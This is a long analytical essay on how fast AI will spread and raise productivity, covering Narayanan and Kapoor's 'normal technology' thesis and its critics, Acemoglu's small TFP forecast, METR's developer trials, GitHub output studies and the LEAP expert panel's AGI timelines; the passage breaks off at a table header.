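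The precedent fits AI only in part. A firm can subscribe to an AI model without scrapping anything, so the equivalent of replacing a factory's engine is cheap. In Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the firm's procedures, job descriptions and contracts correspond to the old factory building. These can last as long as a factory, but managers don't have to wait for them to wear out before changing them. In a longer version of his paper, David (1989) warned that the analogy between computers and electricity has many limitations if people take it too literally.

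The delay was different for other technologies. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam contributed little to British growth until after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. But computing raised productivity much faster than steam did. If each general-purpose technology raises productivity sooner than the one before, AI may take less than the forty years electricity took. Krugman thinks two other episodes deserve as much weight as electrification. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radically new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early.

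### The clarifications of September 2025

Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange because they had never said that AI would plateau. They expect its effects to arrive gradually even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so one weak model is no evidence for their view. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone doubt it either.

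Narayanan and Kapoor saw GPT-5 mainly as a better product. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 decided automatically when to use reasoning, and the use of reasoning rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as evidence that deployment, which makes a tool available, is different from diffusion, in which people change what they do. But the episode also counts somewhat against their forecast, because a single product decision removed a barrier that had lasted for months.

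Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to being called sceptics. They said their expectations about AI and work were toward the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. Daron Acemoglu, for example, forecasts only a small gain in productivity. They doubted that anyone could find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale".

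### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor name few observations that would change their minds. The clearest is in a footnote to the guide, where they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers self-improvement the central disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as access to data or permission to use it.

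In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to building self-improving AI. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that view harder to defend. The finding doesn't refute their main claim that AI will spread over decades, since a company can double the pace of its research without hospitals and courts changing how they work.

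Two other predictions in the essay are easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that some outcomes depend so much on chance that skilled people already perform almost as well as possible.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in 2026, argues that events have already refuted these predictions or soon will. It points out that people have previously mistaken their own limits for limits of the problem. Human predictions of protein shapes levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Proteins are a fairer comparison than chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that fast computation gives machines a decisive advantage. But a protein's shape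 follows from stable physical laws, unlike a voter's choice, which can change on election day.

Narayanan and Kapoor are developing agent tests into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. When AI gains one of these capabilities, they say, it will test much harder their claim that barriers other than capability slow AI's effects. If a system could reliably do an accountant's whole job, for example, the claim would pass if firms still took fifteen years to adopt it and fail if they took two.

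Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025. They decline to describe a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people haven't made yet. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after the essay, asked what could refute a thesis that seems to allow for both slow and fast diffusion. The question is fair, since "decades" could mean anything from about 2045 to the end of the century, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers find the thesis almost tautological.

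### Faster software and firms built around AI

Critics mainly dispute the comparison with earlier technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI has more in common with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years, than with factory motors or personal computers. Software needs no new building, and a company can offer an improved model to every customer on the same day.

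Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment removes one source of delay. In the 1990s, people often had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford a computer at home. Now they have to decide whether to use each new AI tool as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel much faster than it is, because most people decide against most uses of AI, and those who adopt a tool still have to change their habits.

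A second objection is that AI may help with its own adoption. Factory owners had to rearrange their plants around motors, but Second Thoughts suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI could adapt to the existing job. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their needs. Much of that work is programming, the area where AI has been improving fastest.

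Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about outside obstacles only partly answers this objection. AI that learned on the job, as Patel describes, would greatly reduce the organisational obstacles to adoption but reduce the legal ones much less. An agent could connect itself to a company's old database, write the training manual and test itself on last year's cases, but it couldn't accept legal liability or change a licensing law.

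AI might also spread through competition, without slow firms having to change. Second Thoughts mentions start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. If a firm built around AI began with 2% of a market and doubled its share every year, it would pass half the market in the fifth year, even if no rival reorganised.

However, new firms could also build electric factories in 1900, and the change still took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor add that law, liability, public reaction and customers' preferences restrain newcomers too. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and airlines, but less so for advertising, translation or software, where a newcomer needs no licence and an unhappy customer can leave.

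Critics also accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming what they need to prove. Earlier machines helped people carry out their own decisions. If AI eventually makes the decisions and does the work, the history of tools may be a poor guide to it. Second Thoughts argues that the forecast rests mostly on the prediction that AI won't soon become general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and that pattern can't be the evidence for the prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that slow adoption reveals something about institutions but little about AI itself, which could spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it.

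Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They wanted to call the essay "AI as Technology" but thought that title wouldn't convey the contrast with superintelligence. Some readers find the word "normal" harder to justify after this explanation. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* notes that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI systems, which sounds close to AGI.

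The circularity objection is good, but it applies to both sides. Bulls who say AI will break the pattern because it can do everything a person can are also assuming an ability no existing system has. For AI of roughly today's kind, which makes mistakes and needs supervision, past technologies seem a reasonable guide.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with the essay about jobs but not about danger, and in their reply of May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely instead on resilience, which includes better software security, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help for poorly defended hospitals and schools. These defences depend on government agencies, legislation and public money. They admit that the US government is not known for doing such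 work well, so the institutions that delay AI's benefits could also delay these defences.

### How many people use AI, and how much

AI adoption looks much faster when measured by users than by hours of use. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But the same study estimated that AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that AI might be spreading more slowly than personal computers did, after accounting for hours of use and the high price of a computer.

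Their critics say such surveys miss the AI that companies build into their own software, and probably the heaviest users too. Results also depend on who is surveyed. In a 2024 survey cited in McKinsey's *The learning organization*, nine in ten employees used generative AI for work, more than twice the share among all adults. But only 21% were heavy users, and 13% considered their organisation an early adopter.

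Narayanan and Kapoor were less careful about ChatGPT. They dismissed a popular chart showing that it gained 100 million users in about two months, because they argued that curious people will try any app that everyone is talking about. They added that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, and inferred that growth had slowed sharply. But growth then sped up again. In October 2025, a month after the guide came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported 800 million weekly users. Curiosity alone doesn't explain an eightfold increase, though some weekly users may use ChatGPT only once a week.

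The best data on AI adoption among American firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then began to ask whether they used AI in any business function, and about 18% said yes. A chart that joins the two series shows adoption almost doubling at once, but most of the jump came from the new question.

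The share answering yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by around 2031, about eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Factory motors took about forty years to reach the same level.

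That comparison overstates how far AI has spread, however. David's figure is the share of factory power that came from motors, while the Census Bureau counts any firm that uses AI, even if it only asked a chatbot to write one advertisement. The closest equivalent to David's measure is the share of work hours in which people use AI, which was at most 3.5% in 2024. Motors supplied a similar share of factory power in 1899 and took more than twenty years to reach half.

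Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Many companies seem to have adopted AI without reorganising their work around it, like factory owners who bought an electric engine but kept the shafts, though a year is too short to expect much reorganisation to pay off.

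Software development is the main exception, as Karpathy's switch to programming in English and Anthropic's rising output of code suggest. Programmers face unusually few obstacles to adopting AI because tests catch many of their errors, few laws restrict their tools, and they can change how they work themselves. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what slows adoption, but also shows that a profession can change deeply in a year or two when those obstacles are missing.

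Their forecast therefore looks too slow on the number of users but still plausible on how heavily people use AI outside software. The share of work hours that involve AI would test it better than another count of firms using AI. If AI were doing or assisting with half of all office work by 2035, "decades" would have been wrong. If the share were still around 10%, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the pace of adoption, even if models could do nearly all of the work.

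## Acemoglu's forecast of a small gain in productivity

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who won a Nobel prize in 2024, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most about 0.66% over ten years. The estimate appears in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which he first circulated in April 2024. He multiplies the amount of work AI will affect by how much it will save on that work, because AI could assist with half of all office work and still add little to the economy if it saved only a few minutes each time.

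Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the growth in output that doesn't come from adding labour or capital. In an economy of $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one, a 0.66% gain is worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. But it adds less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth when spread over ten years.

### Four numbers multiplied together

Acemoglu's method relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, the whole economy gains roughly that part's share of output times the saving. If deliveries make up 5% of an economy and become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same goods with about 0.5% fewer resources. This works for modest changes, but if deliveries became almost free, people would order far more of them, and 5% would no longer be the right weight.

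The formula needs four numbers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets beside those of other economists:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of costs

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, the share of the economy's work that AI will affect within ten years. The last two multiply to about 14%, the saving on that work after allowing for costs other than labour, such as equipment.

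Acemoglu took three of the inputs from other people's research. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that tasks worth about 20% of GDP were exposed to AI, meaning that an LLM could make them much faster. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues found that at current costs American firms would profit from using it in only 23% of the vision tasks it could help with. Acemoglu applied that figure to AI in general.

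The 27% is the average of two experiments. In one, customer-service staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and in the other, professionals using ChatGPT gained 40%. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56%, because it covered a single narrowly defined task. If the 27% measures extra output, it slightly overstates the saving in labor costs. A worker who produces 27% more per hour costs 21% less per unit of output, because 1/1.27 is about 0.79.

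An early draft used 57% instead of 53.5% for labour's share of costs. That gives a productivity gain of 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted the abstract containing this figure when the draft came out.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments tested easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear right answer. Someone resetting a customer's password knows at once whether it worked, but a doctor treating a persistent cough has to weigh the patient's history and may never find out whether another treatment would have been better. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the affected tasks are hard like the doctor's and that AI saves only a quarter as much on them. The total gain then falls from 0.66% to about 0.54%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, gives Acemoglu's estimate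 as roughly 0.55%.

Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by 1 to 1.5% over the decade, more than it raises TFP. Higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment, which raises output further. In a standard growth model where labour receives 57% of income, a TFP gain of 0.66% eventually raises output by 0.66/0.57, or about 1.2%.

### Which number matters most

The formula multiplies four inputs together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The inputs that matter most are therefore those that could be wrong by the largest factor. No share can exceed 100%, so the exposed share could be at most five times Acemoglu's figure, the profitable share a little over four times, and labour's share of costs less than twice. The two middle rows of the table are illustrative, and each changes only one input.

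| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | Labour's share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Illustrative: AI becomes very cheap to use | 20% | 80% | 27% | 53.5% | 2.3% |
| Illustrative: AI can help with most work | 60% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 2.0% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

The last row comes from *AI and Growth*, in which Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula and got ten times his answer. They object that by using 23%, Acemoglu assumes AI will get no cheaper for ten years. In projections by Svanberg and colleagues, the profitable share rises to about 50% within a decade if costs fall by 22% a year, as the cost of computing had been doing. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

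This is the best objection to Acemoglu's inputs. A firm usually has to pay for a vision system designed for one job but can use the same LLM for hundreds, so the economics of vision may have been a poor guide to LLMs even in 2024. The survey in the previous section also estimated that 0.5–3.5% of all work hours were AI-assisted by August 2024. The top of that range is not far below the 4.6% of work that Acemoglu expected AI to affect by 2034, though using AI for a task doesn't necessarily save 27% of the labour.

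Aghion and Bunel also raised the labour saving. They put the programmers back into the average and reported that the customer-service staff gained 14% in the first month and about 25% after three months. Their 60% for exposure is less convincing. It comes from a study of the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they contain, and the study's results weren't weighted by GDP. A broader definition of exposure probably also includes work where AI helps less, yet Aghion and Bunel apply the same 40% saving to all of it. Their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom.

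In a 2026 paper on Anthropic's website, Korinek, the economist who doubts that general AI would reward workers, and four colleagues presented three scenarios. Using a formula similar to Acemoglu's, they estimate a gain of 0.7% in just six years in the modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, people use it in 60% of the cases where it would help, and each use more than doubles productivity. OECD economists expect AI to add between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth in the United States, according to Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025).

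Other estimates don't use the formula. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matched the effect of computers in the United States around 2000. The economist Jonathan Haskel based his estimate on past investment in software, data and research. The abstract of his talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, gives a central estimate of a gain of up to one point a year in American labour productivity and about 0.3 points in European.

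Acemoglu's forecast is therefore near the bottom of the range among economists, but most of these forecasts are still for much less than an economic revolution. Even Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gain would be spread over ten years.

### New products, faster science and better models

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that Acemoglu distinguishes four ways AI can raise productivity. It can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. His headline figure comes from the first two.

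The formula cannot value new tasks, because a task that nobody does yet has a 0% share of the economy, and multiplying 0% by any saving gives zero. An economist using this method in 1990 could have estimated what computers would save on typing and bookkeeping, but not the value of web search. Acemoglu knows this and discounts new tasks for a different reason. In Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he says that the early internet made clear how much would change, while the AI industry has yet to produce applications that are critical for making existing goods or valuable new ones. He has also warned that some new AI products could have negative social value, in which case GDP would overstate the benefit.

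Acemoglu's forecast also leaves out faster science, as does Aghion and Bunel's main estimate. Automating a given set of tasks raises productivity once, after which growth returns to its old rate, but a method that keeps producing new ideas faster could raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion and Bunel don't estimate this effect, partly because people still have to make and test the millions of new materials an AI system can suggest. *Bridging Distant Ideas (2026)*, a review of the research on this question, describes work by the economist Charles Jones that applies the bottleneck argument to research in general. It also cites a 2026 model in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The measured acceleration of AI research at Anthropic makes this omission more serious than it looked in 2024, but the effect on the wider economy depends on whether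 other sciences speed up too.

Acemoglu's inputs also describe the models of 2023 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity (2025)* reran the calculation after experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the leading models cut the time people needed for a task by 8%, and extending that trend for ten years gave a productivity gain of 19.9%. Better models alone could not produce that gain under Acemoglu's original assumptions, because even if AI did every exposed task at no cost, his formula would give 0.20 × 0.57, or about 11%. Reaching 19.9% requires a larger exposed share or a more generous way of counting the savings, and a trend from a few years of experiments must last for ten more.

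A firm has no reason to automate a task until a machine can do it at least as cheaply as a person, and if it switches at exactly that point, it saves nothing at first. Jones and Tonetti show that the gains come later, because machines improve faster than people do, by an estimated 5 percentage points a year or more. If a person and a machine both do a job for $100, and the machine's relative cost falls at that rate, the machine does the job for about $61 ten years later. The benefit can therefore keep growing long after the firm automates the task, and a ten-year forecast captures only part of it.

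### What Acemoglu says now

In July 2026 Acemoglu wrote an essay for the first issue of *The Humanist Review*, a magazine published by Microsoft AI. He still expects AI to add around 1.5% to GDP in ten years, but calls his estimate that it may replace only 5% of human work in that time "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. Rediff's *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'* quotes Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsing the 5% figure.

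He concedes that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but maintains that the forecast is holding up overall because few applications are both easy to adopt and able to change how firms produce things. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the essay, he now reaches the 5% by assuming that AI will be able to do about 20% of work by the end of the 2020s, and that firms will automate only a quarter of that in ten years because electricity and computers also spread slowly.

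The paper based the corresponding figure, an almost identical 23%, on the cost of computer vision. The new reason is better because it doesn't depend on the price of one technology in 2024, but it makes the forecast depend on the comparison with electricity. If AI spreads faster than electric motors did, Acemoglu's formula gives a larger gain.

Acemoglu argues partly from his own experience that capable software can disappoint. He has used Dragon, a speech-recognition program, since he began having trouble with his hands in 1997. Its maker claimed 99% accuracy for a recent version. But one wrong word in a hundred can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email he dictates.

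Acemoglu also thinks the gain will be small partly because of what developers choose to build. He wants them to build tools that let workers do things they couldn't do before, such as a tool that shows a teacher which part of a lesson pupils have missed and suggests how to group them. In *Do we need to redirect AI* (2026), he argues that human and machine intelligence differ so much that they are more likely to complement than to substitute for each other. If developers followed his advice, the gain could exceed his forecast, but his theory of how AI raises productivity would still be right.

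### Programmers with and without AI

Forecasts like these are easiest to check in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records. In the best-known experiment, run by METR between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

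This result fitted Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks. The developers knew things about their projects that no model had been given, and any change had to suit years of earlier decisions. The result also showed that people's impressions are poor evidence, since a survey taken before the trial would have found that AI sped the developers up.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new developers 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

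The bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks because METR might have required them to do those tasks without AI. One admitted avoiding any issue that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged people too.

This can distort the result a lot. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each. AI saves 5% of the time on the five-hour tasks and cuts the 20-hour tasks to two hours each. All ten would take 80 hours by hand but 42 with AI, a saving of 48%. If the developer submits only the five-hour tasks, the experiment will find a saving of 5%.

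METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and were only very weak evidence of the true size of the effect. Other problems influenced the estimates less predictably. Developers sometimes ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. They also wrote different amounts of documentation and tests depending on whether they had AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)* tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The experiment's overall speed-up was about 6%, and the reanalysis raised it to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. These corrections still rely on the tasks developers submitted, so they can't show how AI affected the ones developers cared most about.

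The original trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended jobs because small, well-defined ones suited the study better. The 19% figure may therefore have overstated the slowdown even in early 2025, and by 2026 it was clearly out of date as a description of AI coding tools.

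METR (2026) has since surveyed developers, asking separately how much faster AI makes them and how much more value they produce. The distinction matters because someone who can now build a small tool in ten minutes may build five that wouldn't have been worth an afternoon each. But METR warns that people have difficulty answering such questions accurately, and its own first trial is the clearest example.

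### From written code to software people use

Companies don't profit from a faster programmer until the code reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched their activity with records of their AI use. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a project, by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

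The gains were much smaller at later stages. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted all three kinds of tool started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use. MIT Sloan adds that downloads and user reviews didn't increase correspondingly.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and anything well below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. With two equally important inputs, A for AI's work and H for human work, and an elasticity of 0.25, output is

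(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If both inputs start at 1 and A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises by only 24%. Even if A became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the example shows why even a much better coding model might barely increase the number of releases until the human part of the work changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review (2026)* examined one company that had set its developers a "2x mandate" and where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally checks before it goes into the product. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

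The firm coped by reducing human review. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers approved about twice as many without comment. For every 100 requests at the start, 11 went in without human review. Later there were 310 requests, and about 99 went in without it. Automated review rose from 19% to 84% of requests, so many of these changes still got some kind of check. Whether that check was good enough will depend on how many faults appear later, which a count of merged code doesn't measure.

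Requests written by AI also took 22% longer to complete, after controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change. A company can therefore merge far more code even though each change spends longer in the queue.

None of this proves that AI coding tools are worth little. The GitHub study compared people who chose to adopt AI with similar people who hadn't, and the two groups can differ in ways researchers don't see. Many programs that companies write for their own use never appear in an app store. People also spend limited hours on their phones, so a better app may take users from a worse one without raising total use. Still, these studies measured output instead of relying on people's estimates of their own, and they found large gains in writing code and much smaller ones in finished products.

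### Why a large saving becomes a small one

A saving also shrinks because each task is a small part of a job and each occupation is a small part of the economy. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write code, writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's week, and programmers account for 3% of the country's wages. The saving is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.03, or 0.45% of labour costs. If labour makes up 57% of all costs, the economy saves about 0.26%. These inputs are illustrative, but a tool that makes a group of people twice as fast at their main task can easily have an effect this size on GDP.

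The reasoning behind Hulten's theorem assumes that firms can use the time they save. Delays elsewhere can prevent this. If a company uses its spare hours to make more apps that compete for the same customers, it also loses much of the benefit, though customers may gain from better or cheaper products.

Over a longer period, an effect called Baumol's cost disease also appears. As one activity becomes cheaper, it makes up a smaller share of total spending, and the activities that haven't improved make up a larger share. If code became nearly free, most spending on software would go to design, sales and support. Further improvements in writing code would then matter less and less to the economy. The effect would weaken if AI also improved those other activities, which is why bulls care about how general the technology is.

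### Jobs can disappear without a boom

AI can have a large effect on workers even if it raises productivity only a little. Suppose a firm pays ten people a total of $500,000 a year to process invoices and replaces them with an AI system that costs $475,000 a year. All ten lose their jobs, and the firm saves 5% of what it spent on invoices. If the system cost $50,000 instead, the firm would save 90%. It could cut prices and expand, and its customers would have more to spend elsewhere, which would create work for other people.

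Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have shown that automation's effect on the demand for labour depends on whether the displacement of workers outweighs the extra demand created by higher productivity. Barely profitable automation is the worst case for workers because it displaces them without making anybody much richer. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore less reassuring than the headlines about it suggest. He is optimistic about the number of jobs at risk because he expects AI to affect few tasks, not because he expects small gains.

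In July 2025 he said he expected no existing occupation to have disappeared within five or ten years, which is easier to check than his figure for TFP. The forecast is safe because an occupation can lose most of its workers and still exist. The employment evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also fits his view, because the early-career workers who seemed to be in less demand are a small part of the labour force. But the weaker demand for them could be an early sign of a larger fall in employment if employers stop hiring before they start dismissing people.

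### A small effect or a late one

Acemoglu says that AI's effect doesn't show up in the productivity statistics yet. But researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that, in roughly the first two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American output per hour grew a total of about 1.9 percentage points more than its 2015–2019 trend, or about 0.7 points a year. That is ten times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to TFP each year.

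But AI can't easily explain all of it. Even if AI assisted with 3.5% of work hours, the top of the range for August 2024, and saved 27% of the labour in those hours, it would save about 1% of all labour. At the bottom of the range, the saving would be closer to 0.1%. Output per hour was also still recovering from the pandemic, and it rises when firms buy more equipment, a contribution TFP is meant to exclude. The figures are consistent with an effect larger than Acemoglu's forecast, but don't demonstrate one.

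Ordinary fluctuations in TFP growth make Acemoglu's forecast harder to test. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of about one percentage point and the years are independent. The uncertainty in an average over n years is then 1/√n points. If an effect must be at least twice the uncertainty to be detected with reasonable confidence, an economist would need more than 800 years of data to detect 0.07 points a year, and about 11 years to distinguish Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points from Acemoglu's 0.07. National statistics could therefore show by the mid-2030s that Acemoglu's forecast was far off, though they could never confirm his exact figure.

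The other possibility is a delayed effect, which looks the same as a small one in its early years. In the illustrative table below, the small effect grows steadily to 0.66% in ten years and then stops. The delayed effect follows an S-shaped curve toward 7% and is halfway there after 12 years. Its value in year t is 7/(1 + e^(−0.4(t − 12))).

| Years since the start | Small effect | Delayed effect |
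|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 6 | 0.40% | 0.58% |
| 10 | 0.66% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.66% | 6.7% |

After three years, the delayed effect is slightly smaller than the other. After six, the gap is still under a fifth of a percentage point, far too small to detect in national data. So no one can tell from flat productivity in 2026 whether AI is overrated or a boom is on its way, because the two effects wouldn't yet differ noticeably.

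It also isn't clear when to start counting the lag between AI's arrival and its effect on productivity. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when researchers turned from hand-written rules to machine learning. They note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, a lag that would put AI's effect in the mid-2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put it in the 2050s.

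Evidence from inside companies could settle the matter sooner. If the productivity gains are only delayed, firms that have reorganised their work around AI should already be gaining much more than firms that have only bought subscriptions. In software, releases should begin to catch up with commits as companies find faster ways to review and test AI-written code. If the amount of code doubles again by 2028 while releases remain about 30% above their old level and people use no more software than before, Acemoglu's low figure will be easier to believe, at least for programming, where AI has so far been most useful.

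## Expert panels that place general AI near mid-century

The forecasts so far have come from people who chose to argue a case in public, so they aren't a representative sample. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asks several hundred experts the same questions and publishes the spread of their answers. The typical expert on its panel expects AGI around 2050, more than twenty years later than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

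### The panel and its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, describes the LEAP project. The project began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency.

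The surveys are monthly, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early ones. When forecasting a quantity, experts give a middle estimate and a range. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030 and saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. A median alone doesn't show how widely the forecasts spread. Across all such questions, about half of the total spread comes from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement among experts.

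The survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The survey asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists, not for the probability that it will exist. This means the panel can judge whether the forecast came true, but it also makes the answers harder to interpret. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal showed this with an earlier question, which asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the paper at first reported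 this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Suppose a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it hadn't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking what the panel would say, because it wanted questions it could score.

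The AGI question is clearer because panelists give a probability instead of a share of people, but they still have to guess how their colleagues will judge. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks the panel will take five years to agree should answer 2050.

A commenter on titotal's post noticed that the three scenarios offered to panelists for 2030 would hide pessimism about AI progress. Even the slowest had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers, so panelists who expected less had no way to say so.

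### What a median of 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the medians of 80% and 50% to get 40% does not reliably give the experts' median probability of AGI by 2050. Each median is taken separately across people, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. The table shows two invented panels of three experts.

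| Panel and member | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
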